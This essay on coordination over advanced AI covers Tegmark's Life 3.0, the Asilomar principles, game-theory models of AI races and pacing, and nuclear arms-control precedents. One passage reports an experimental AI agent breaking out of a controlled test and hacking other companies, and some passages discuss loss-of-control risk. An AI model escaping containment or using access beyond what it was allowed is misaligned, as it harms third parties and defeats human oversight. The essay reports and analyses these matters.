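# Coordination on advanced AI among the most powerful states and companies since 2017

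## The 2017 assumption and how to test it

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those likely to follow them. A handful of companies build such systems, mostly in the United States and China. Many of the people who run or staff those companies think the technology could do enormous harm. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI. The older, narrower sense applies throughout.)

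Rivals who fear a common danger may still race towards it, each taking less care than it would like because it fears falling behind. The alternative is coordination, in which rivals adjust what they do because of what the others do or have promised to do. By this definition, two governments that hold a summit and issue a declaration haven't coordinated if each then does what it had already planned. Pacing is a kind of coordination in which several developers deliberately slow AI development down or take it in stages, so a company that stops by itself isn't pacing.

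In 2017, a popular book and a short list of principles gave people reasons to hope that the most powerful states and companies would coordinate on advanced AI.

### *Life 3.0* and the flight home

Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with four others, including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to prevent powerful technologies from causing disasters. Tegmark's second book for a general audience, *Life 3.0*, came out in August 2017. The title comes from a way of sorting living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Evolution fixes both the bodies and the behaviour of the simplest organisms. Humans can change their behaviour through learning and culture. Life 3.0 could also redesign its hardware, and an advanced AI might be the first example.

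*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) begins with a short story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a company that coordinates with nobody outside it. The team switches on an AI that is good at designing better AI, and by nightfall the AI is on its tenth version. The team hides the work from governments because it expects them to shut the project down or steal the code. Its members know the plan is extremely dangerous, but they go ahead because they believe someone less idealistic will otherwise get there first. Tegmark likens this to the reasoning of many physicists who joined the Manhattan Project.

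The epilogue is a true story with the opposite mood. Tegmark wrote it on 9 January 2017, while flying home from San Francisco to Boston after a conference his institute had just held at Asilomar, in California. He wrote that he felt "more optimistic about the future of life than I have in a long time". The attendees included Elon Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page, and research leaders from DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, is in the group photograph. Tegmark also lists economists, legal scholars and philosophers, but he mentions no government delegation.

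In the epilogue, Tegmark claims only "mindful optimism", the expectation that good things will happen if people plan carefully and work hard for them. He borrows a distinction from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson between this and unconditional optimism, like expecting the sun to rise. Tegmark does not forecast that companies or states will cooperate. In a polarised and chaotic world, he writes, teams racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across the board) "will feel more pressure to cut corners on safety than to cooperate".

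Tegmark urges everyone to talk about the future they want, find shared goals and settle conflicts before the technology takes off. As a plan for avoiding disaster, this advice assumes that the people with the most power over AI will discuss its risks seriously, and that those discussions will persuade them to hold back from a reckless race.

By January 2017, Tegmark had seen real progress in how openly people discussed AI risk and in funding for safety research. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the most alarming word the organisers could get into an open letter was "pitfalls". Two years later, most of the people at Asilomar signed statements about superintelligence and existential risk. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, about three hundred teams applied for roughly ten times that sum, and a panel picked thirty-seven of them. But a company can fund or endorse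 safety research without giving up any of its lead, and Tegmark describes nobody at either meeting agreeing to delay a product or forgo an advance. Tegmark recalls that Musk, before giving the money, worried that a safety programme might give false comfort and let reckless researchers push on while supporting safety only in words. Tegmark also counts among the good signs of those years the launch of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with a billion-dollar commitment and is now one of the leading competitors in the AI race.

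### The Asilomar principles

The conference also produced a document, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Four of its twenty-three principles bear on coordination:

- Principle 4, on research culture, calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among those who research and develop AI.
- Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
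- Principle 18 reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
- Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity, "rather than one state or organization".

The principles are narrower than their reputation suggests. Principle 5 is addressed to "teams" and concerns safety standards, not the speed of development. The only arms race mentioned in the list is one in weapons. None of the twenty-three principles calls for slower development, though Principle 22 comes closest by requiring strict safety and control measures for AI that improves or copies itself.

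The way the principles were adopted explains some of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers gathered existing views on how to manage AI before the meeting, condensed them into a list and revised it after surveying the people they had invited. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording and sometimes produced several versions of one principle. A final survey of everyone present measured support for each version, and only those with at least 90 per cent made the list. Some got more than 97 per cent. That threshold makes the agreement impressive, but it also excludes anything that more than a tenth of the room didn't support. Tegmark admits that some popular principles missed the threshold, including favourites of his own. He insists that the remaining principles are substantive, and he tests this by negating them.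 For example, anyone who says superintelligence is impossible contradicts principle 19. This test shows that the principles rule out certain opinions, but not that they rule out anything a company planned to do.

The Asilomar principles are not binding. People signed as individuals, and nobody monitors compliance or penalizes violations. The Future of Life Institute's web page now shows 5,720 signatures. Legislators have been willing to praise the list, which requires little of them. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution before the California Legislature, would have expressed support for the list as a set of "guiding values". On autonomous weapons, where the principle is most concrete, the institute reported in September 2026, nearly ten years after the principles were published, that ministers and UN officials were calling on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument.

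People close to the project had doubts from the beginning. That August, the institute's own writer, Conn (2017), collected reactions to principle 5 in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* The AI professor Susan Craw thought the principle would be "quite difficult to police", except through people accepting it. The philosopher Susan Schneider pointed to countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Musk, who had been at Asilomar, said companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor who raced while they held back would crush them. Patrick Lin, another philosopher, was more hopeful and thought a cooperative culture had to come first. Conn also noted that the Partnership on AI, the industry's new body for this sort of cooperation, consisted mainly of Western organisations, while companies in China were trying to catch up with American and European ones.

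### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed Tegmark's *Life 3.0* for the Guardian in September 2017, in an essay Gulf News also ran as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He liked the book and thought Tegmark was probably right to treat superintelligence as an event of cosmic importance, but he worried about who would act on it. AI had not been a major subject in any election campaign, he noted, and most politicians seemed to have no opinion about it. "Current political mechanisms barely manage to make decisions on the scale of decades," he wrote, and he doubted they could handle millennia. He expected small-time politicians, marketing experts and shareholders anxious about quarterly revenue to settle the matter on short-term grounds.

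That passage makes two arguments, which have aged differently. The first is about time horizons. The best reply is that coordination on AI never required anyone to plan for millennia. The cosmic stakes are a reason to act, but the actions are ordinary and near-term, such as agreeing on a safety test, letting inspectors in or delaying a training run. The time horizon has also shrunk. In a 2026 conversation with Harari, Tegmark remarked that most serious technical people he knew had "stopped talking about decades from now". The danger may therefore arrive during politicians' terms of office, even if they find more distant dangers hard to deal with.

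In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts and was at Asilomar, takes the reply further. She grants that coordinating to avoid building more dangerous AI sounds impossible in the abstract, because of geopolitics and game theory, but asks what the difficulty is in practice. Four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A problem that depends on so few people, who already say they agree about the danger, looks quite different from one that requires the voters of every country to care about the far future.

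Harari's other argument, about shareholders and quarterly revenue, still holds, because those few people run companies with investors and competitors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another Asilomar participant, said in New Delhi early in 2026 that he believes each chief executive of the main AI companies "wants to disarm", but that none can do so "unilaterally" (Fortune, 2026). *Life 3.0* contains little about this problem. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review for New Left Review, Impett complained that the book contains more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". The criticism is fair, since the epilogue describes many people persuading one another but almost none of the pressures they face at work.

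### What Tegmark has said since

Tegmark has continued to assess the 2017 assumption in public. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but nobody paused. Six months later he said he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. His impression was that many corporate leaders privately favoured a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" that none of them could stop alone. His remarks amount to a mixed verdict on the 2017 assumption, since the leaders were willing to talk but this did not lead to a pause.

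In a June 2025 interview on Epoch TV, *Max Tegmark* (2025), Tegmark called it a "painful truth" that people were much closer to working out how to build such systems than how to control them. In February 2026, during a dispute between the US Department of War and an AI developer, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which he said that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to write the limits into law. That summer OpenAI disclosed that an experimental AI agent had broken out of a controlled test and hacked several other companies. Tegmark called the agent a "canary in the coal mine" on Democracy Now! In October he debated Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who calls him a "doomer". Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed over whether the breakout was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that corporate self-regulation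 won't work.

In the 2017 epilogue, Tegmark based his hopes on a community of researchers and executives who had begun to feel like one team. He now relies on legislation that would apply whether or not the executives feel that way. This change isn't a formal retraction, and in 2017 he hadn't promised that goodwill would be enough.

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and within a day or so Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei and Musk had both been at Asilomar. A reader of *Life 3.0* could take this as the assumption coming true, though a reader of Harari could answer that three competitors had only said they would like the race to be slower.

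### Three claims and five steps

Both readers have a point, because the assumption combines three claims: that powerful actors will talk about the risks, that they will agree on something, and that they will change what they do. Evidence that they talk is the easiest to find, and people often present it as if it also proved the other two claims.

Agreements also differ in how much they ask of the parties. A scale of five steps keeps the differences in view.

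1. **Contact.** Rivals exchange views or proposals, and nobody owes anything afterwards. In October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. Such an incident channel is an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. A plan to propose one is contact; setting it up would rank higher. Unofficial or "track-two" dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments, belongs on this step at most.
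2. **Shared statement.** Rivals put their names to the same words, without undertaking to do anything in particular. The Asilomar principles are an example.
3. **Voluntary commitment.** An actor publicly promises specific conduct and faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports.
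4. **Independently checked commitment.** Somebody other than the promiser can find out whether the promise holds. If those evaluators get the offices, badges and laptops that Amodei has proposed for them, and can see whether a company follows its own safety rules, then the rules they monitor reach this step. Verification is the general word for the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.
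5. **Binding limit with penalties.** A law or treaty forbids something and makes breaches costly. An example would be a treaty that capped the compute for any one AI system, with trade sanctions for cheating. (Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI.)

The scale measures the form of an agreement, not whether the parties comply with it. A company may fully keep a voluntary promise while a state cheats on a treaty. So the claim that powerful actors will change what they do needs separate evidence, whatever step an agreement has reached.

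The claim about talking needs evidence of repeated discussions of specific dangers between people who can commit their governments or companies. The evidence is stronger if the talks continue when relations worsen for other reasons. Refusals to meet count against the claim, as do meetings that only unofficial experts attend and meetings where AI safety is mentioned in the communiqué but wasn't on the agenda. Private confidences of the sort that Tegmark and Russell describe are weak support, because they are second-hand and an executive risks nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did.

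Agreement requires rivals to have accepted a common text clear enough for an outsider to tell whether a party has complied. The signatories matter as much as the wording, because a pact among allies, or among Western companies only, leaves out the competitor each member cites as its reason for hurrying. If every party could accept the wording without changing its plans, the text is evidence against the claim, however prominent the signing.

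Action is the hardest to establish, because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence would be a developer or state giving up something valuable, such as a release date or the secrecy of a data centre, because a rival had done the same or promised to, and sticking to that decision when defecting looked advantageous. Promises broken without consequences for the promiser count against the claim, as does conduct that doesn't change after a commitment. A slowdown alone proves little either way, because developers also slow down when chips run short or a product isn't ready, and they can describe the delay as restraint.

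## What game theory predicts about rivals who fear the same danger

Whether defecting looks advantageous to a party depends on how much it values each outcome and what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. It can show what would have to be true for talks to lead to restraint, but it can't forecast what Beijing or OpenAI will do.

### Two rivals and two choices

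Suppose two rivals, companies or states, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Payoffs measure whatever the rivals care about. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because both run risks that neither wanted. A rival that restrains alone gets 0. What game theory predicts then depends on the payoff for racing alone.

| Your choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
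|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 in the first version, 3 in the second | 2 |

In the version where racing against a rival that restrains is worth 5, restraint against that rival is worth 4. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 and restraint is worth 0. Racing is better whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 4 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. Promises to restrain don't help, because even a player who fully believed the other's promise would race.

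Now suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would be left with a machine it can't control. Each side still does better to race if the other races, but it now does better to restrain itself if the other does. Let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore worth more when *p* is above two thirds. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who need everybody's help to bring down a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. Which one the rivals settle on depends on whether they trust each other.

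So the value of talking depends on which game the rivals are playing. In a stag hunt, a summit that raised each side's estimate of *p* from 60 to 70 per cent would end the race, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would make no difference.

Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that in the first version a rival that races alone has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and losing 4. Its expected loss is 2, so racing alone now yields 3 instead of 5. With a penalty of 4, any chance of detection above 25 per cent makes restraint the better response to a restrained rival. But rivals who distrust each other enough will still race in a stag hunt. Even if detection were certain, each side would restrain itself only if it thought the other was more than 40 per cent likely to do the same.

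### Five ways to make restraint pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the same comparison to AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

- **High trust:** the company thinks it more likely that the others will cooperate (*p*).
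- **Shared upside:** mutual restraint pays more (the 4).
- **Low exposure:** restraining alone costs less (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** racing alone pays less (the 5 or the 3).
- **Shared downside:** mutual racing pays less (the 2).

In the stag hunt, a one-point improvement in any of the four payoffs lowers how confident a company must be that its rival will cooperate from two thirds to a half. Negotiators could therefore work on whichever payoff is easiest to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true. Product liability, regulators and wary customers already make such adjustments in other industries, and Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies don't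 race to the bottom on safety.

Repeated interaction also helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble a stag hunt. But very rapid AI progress may leave developers with something closer to a single round.

In this analysis, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable investment in safety, however hard it competes in everything else. That is close to the Asilomar principle on race avoidance and well short of pacing. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which the paper acknowledges may be false. If latecomers do just as well, companies have much less reason to cut corners on safety.

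### A race with many teams

Real races can have more than two competitors, and each can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model with both features, which several later models extend.

In one model of an AI race, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

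Start with the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that trims its safety slightly improves its chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other side, it had a one-in-*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

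*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. More enmity makes losing worse and has the same effect. A larger µ works the other way, because skill then decides more of the race and corner-cutting decides less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

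| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader gambles if the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is usually more likely than a field where every team is weak. But in the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners adds a lot of speed, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

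The teams in this model choose once and can't make agreements, so the model describes what coordination would have to overcome. The paper suggests merging teams and building trust between nations, so that the teams could then agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. It also acknowledges a conflict in this advice, because secrecy about capabilities may make a race safer but hinders the trust that an agreement needs.

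### Why rivals miss deals that both prefer

The standard explanation for why two sides that would both rather have 4 than 2 don't sign an agreement comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. They can also face a commitment problem, in which both would accept a deal if it lasted but at least one will have a reason to break it later.

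Invented numbers can illustrate the commitment problem. Two states dispute something worth 100. War costs each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. An even split gives both 50. Now suppose that a new technology will give one state a 90 per cent chance of winning in a year. War will then be worth 80 to that state, so it will insist on at least 80 and leave the other with 20 or less. The declining state expects this and prefers to fight today for an expected 40. Both would do better with a lasting even split, and the rising state may sincerely offer one, but nothing would force it to keep to the deal once it is stronger.

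A race for superintelligence would be a more extreme case of this problem if the winner could dictate terms afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds a significant risk that states would fight before one of them gets there. Only one country can be first, but Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war and are better understood as commitment problems. Rivals could in principle agree to share the benefits of being first, or toss a coin for first place, but the winner might not share and the loser might not accept the toss.

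For an AI agreement to last, its terms therefore have to remain attractive to whichever party gains the most power while it is in force, even if all parties signed sincerely.

### What rivals can see

Later models examine the role of information more closely. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the rule that the highest score always wins and lets luck play a part. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and when decisiveness is extreme, the model reduces to Armstrong's. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a larger advantage. If states can see each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. The dangerous effect is stronger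 only in highly decisive races. In other races, public knowledge is safer than secrecy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force could not tell that he was bluffing, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik had a similar effect for the opposite reason, since everybody could see that the Soviet lead was real and narrow. The researchers chose four such cases, one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases are illustrations rather than a test of the model.

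Seeing what a rival does is different from seeing how strong it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. A firm weighs how much another month of development would raise its future profits against the chance that the month ends in disaster. If profits would rise by 5 per cent and the risk is 2 per cent, it carries on. Once the risk outweighs the gain even for a firm whose rival has already stopped, both firms stop, provided each can immediately see what the other does. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Every equilibrium also ends in ruin when each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop.

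Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. A firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, both keep racing. At middling levels of trust, a small increase in transparency can therefore do harm, even though a large increase helps.

These findings conflict with Armstrong's less than they seem to, because the two concern different kinds of information. Knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a team to gamble, while knowing whether the rival has stopped allows the team to stop too. Unfortunately, an inspector who visits a data centre to check whether a rival has stopped may also learn a good deal about how strong it is.

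### When restraint holds, and for how long

In September 2026, after Amodei's call to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh asked under what conditions profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without government help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. When it is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

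In the model, whether a risk is "high" depends only on the profits the firms themselves would lose. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when they race, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Pacing together then lowers each firm's profit growth by about 10 percentage points, so in the model they prefer it only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if the firms care about anyone else.

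States face the added problem that one of them usually leads. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, while a capable and very hostile one may take the risk earlier. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries, without an outside enforcer. When being first is worth a great deal, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

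Even a bargain that holds at first may not last. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a pause between two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Each country's payoff is 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for undetected cheating, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for restraint while the other cheats. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. If a country detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat's payoff falls to 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is then enough to remove the expected gain from cheating, although a country that cheated would still get away with it about two times in three.

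But compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier: 12 months at the start, under nine after a year and under six after two. The other side has to watch more closely each month, until the watching costs more than the agreement is worth. In his example that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring stretches the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means there is no agreement at all. (Whether inspectors could find a secret programme in the first place is a technical question that the model leaves open.)

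His estimates of what a pause would achieve depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both. With that assumption, he puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race and 7 per cent after a joint two-year pause. Without it, the risk after the pause is 79 per cent.

A government may also try to slow its own companies while a rival speeds on. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether it could promise both a cap on the monthly risk and a limit on the delay. He represents the rival only as a deadline of about a year, the AI Futures Project's guess at how long the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader. In his scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the cap, and making it safe enough would take about 17 of the 30 months available if all compute went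 to safety. The government could therefore keep both promises, but only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. At the lowest productivity for which his main policy works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' AI services.

### Restraint by threat

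Rivals might also hold each other back without an agreement, and this would count as coordination even if they never communicated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, describes how the threat of sabotage could have this effect. If the United States and China each expected the other to disable or destroy its data centres, neither would gain much by racing to superintelligence. In the worked example, a 50 per cent chance of losing 4 removes the gain from racing alone, whether the loss comes from a treaty body's penalty or an enemy's sabotage.

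The three also explained why fear of the technology alone might not be enough. They wrote that officials who can't bear to fall behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". In Armstrong's terms, enmity would then be close to 1.

Much of the criticism concerns whether anyone would carry out the threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might, but both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside. Politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are even less likely to take that risk. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Another sceptic, David Abecassis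 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Rendall and colleagues still take the danger of an attack seriously. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when sabotage would do the least damage, and most believable in a crisis, when a mistake would be worst. Deterrence also requires a believable promise that a country which holds back won't be attacked. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so a country may be unable to prove that it has held back.

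### Which game the players think they are in

All these results depend on payoffs that researchers chose. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" two central values in his agreement game, which are how much survival and strategic control are worth to a country. The models can show what follows if racing alone has a payoff of 5 or 3, but not which value a president or chief executive would assign to it.

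Informed people disagree about that number. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, partly because a comfortable lead would let it slow down later and get safety right. If he is right, racing alone has a high payoff. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack first and Washington cares about safety once it is ahead. In their view, a country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. Anyone who takes the danger of losing control seriously will put the payoff for winning alone well below 5.

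They also doubt that both superpowers are racing at all. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his government has also loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if the two are racing. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a racing China "almost entirely constructed" by people and companies tied to the United States. Secret government activity could prove them wrong. If they are right, the United States may be acting as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma while China is not, and may lead China to start doing the same.

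Company leaders have said more about their preferences, but their statements don't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each firm wants to slow down if its rivals do, as in a stag hunt. But in both versions of the game, each player gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, so a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether executives would secretly continue after everyone else had stopped, and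 an executive in either game has good reason to say no.

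## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Rivals have decided before whether to hold back a dangerous technology, and their actions are better evidence of their preferences than anything executives say in interviews. But this evidence applies to AI only by analogy, so a nuclear treaty that held for fifteen years is grounds for hope only if the conditions that made it hold also exist for AI.

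### The Baruch Plan and the hotline

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own. After Hiroshima, governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI researchers draw from nuclear history. In one such proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a group of American officials and scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer called for an international authority to own the world's dangerous nuclear materials and plants. They had little faith in inspections and preferred to control the raw materials, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant.

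The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding penalties for cheating that no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first, discussing checks afterwards and keeping the veto. The Americans wanted controls first and would shrink their arsenal in stages, each one only after the matching controls were working, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. This was Fearon's commitment problem, because either order left one side exposed while it waited for the other to act.

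On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune's report, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the result "a historic agreement on major principles". But the Soviet Union, the government the Americans most wanted to restrain, could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was dead. *Negotiating International Control*, by historians at the US Department of Energy, calls the whole exchange "a debate in name only".

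A more generous American offer might not have helped. Stalin's papers, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose checks of any kind. But Soviet work on the bomb never slowed. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, since he knew Truman would keep his. A country that leads in AI should expect similar suspicion of its proposals. The review of nuclear analogies cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

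The two governments did much better with a smaller aim. Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, each had proposed faster communication between leaders that year, but as part of a draft treaty on general disarmament that was making no progress. In December the United States suggested that such measures could go ahead separately, and the two sides signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The crisis had persuaded both governments to stop making an easy measure wait for a difficult one.

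The 1963 hotline was a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department account, Washington used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about American fleet movements. The leaders used it again in 1973, and their governments modernised it three times. The agreement didn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and neither could gain by cheating. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step". A ban on nuclear tests above ground followed within two months, but it did little to slow the growth of the arsenals (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). An AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be a similarly modest agreement.

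### With inspectors and without

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, took much longer. Talks began in May 1982. The Soviet Union broke them off in November 1983, when the United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe, and the two sides did not agree on a new format until January 1985. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in July 1991, more than nine years after talks began. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and settling who would inherit its obligations delayed entry into force until December 1994. Sokov writes in *START I Treaty* that it is probably the longest treaty in history. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 warheads.

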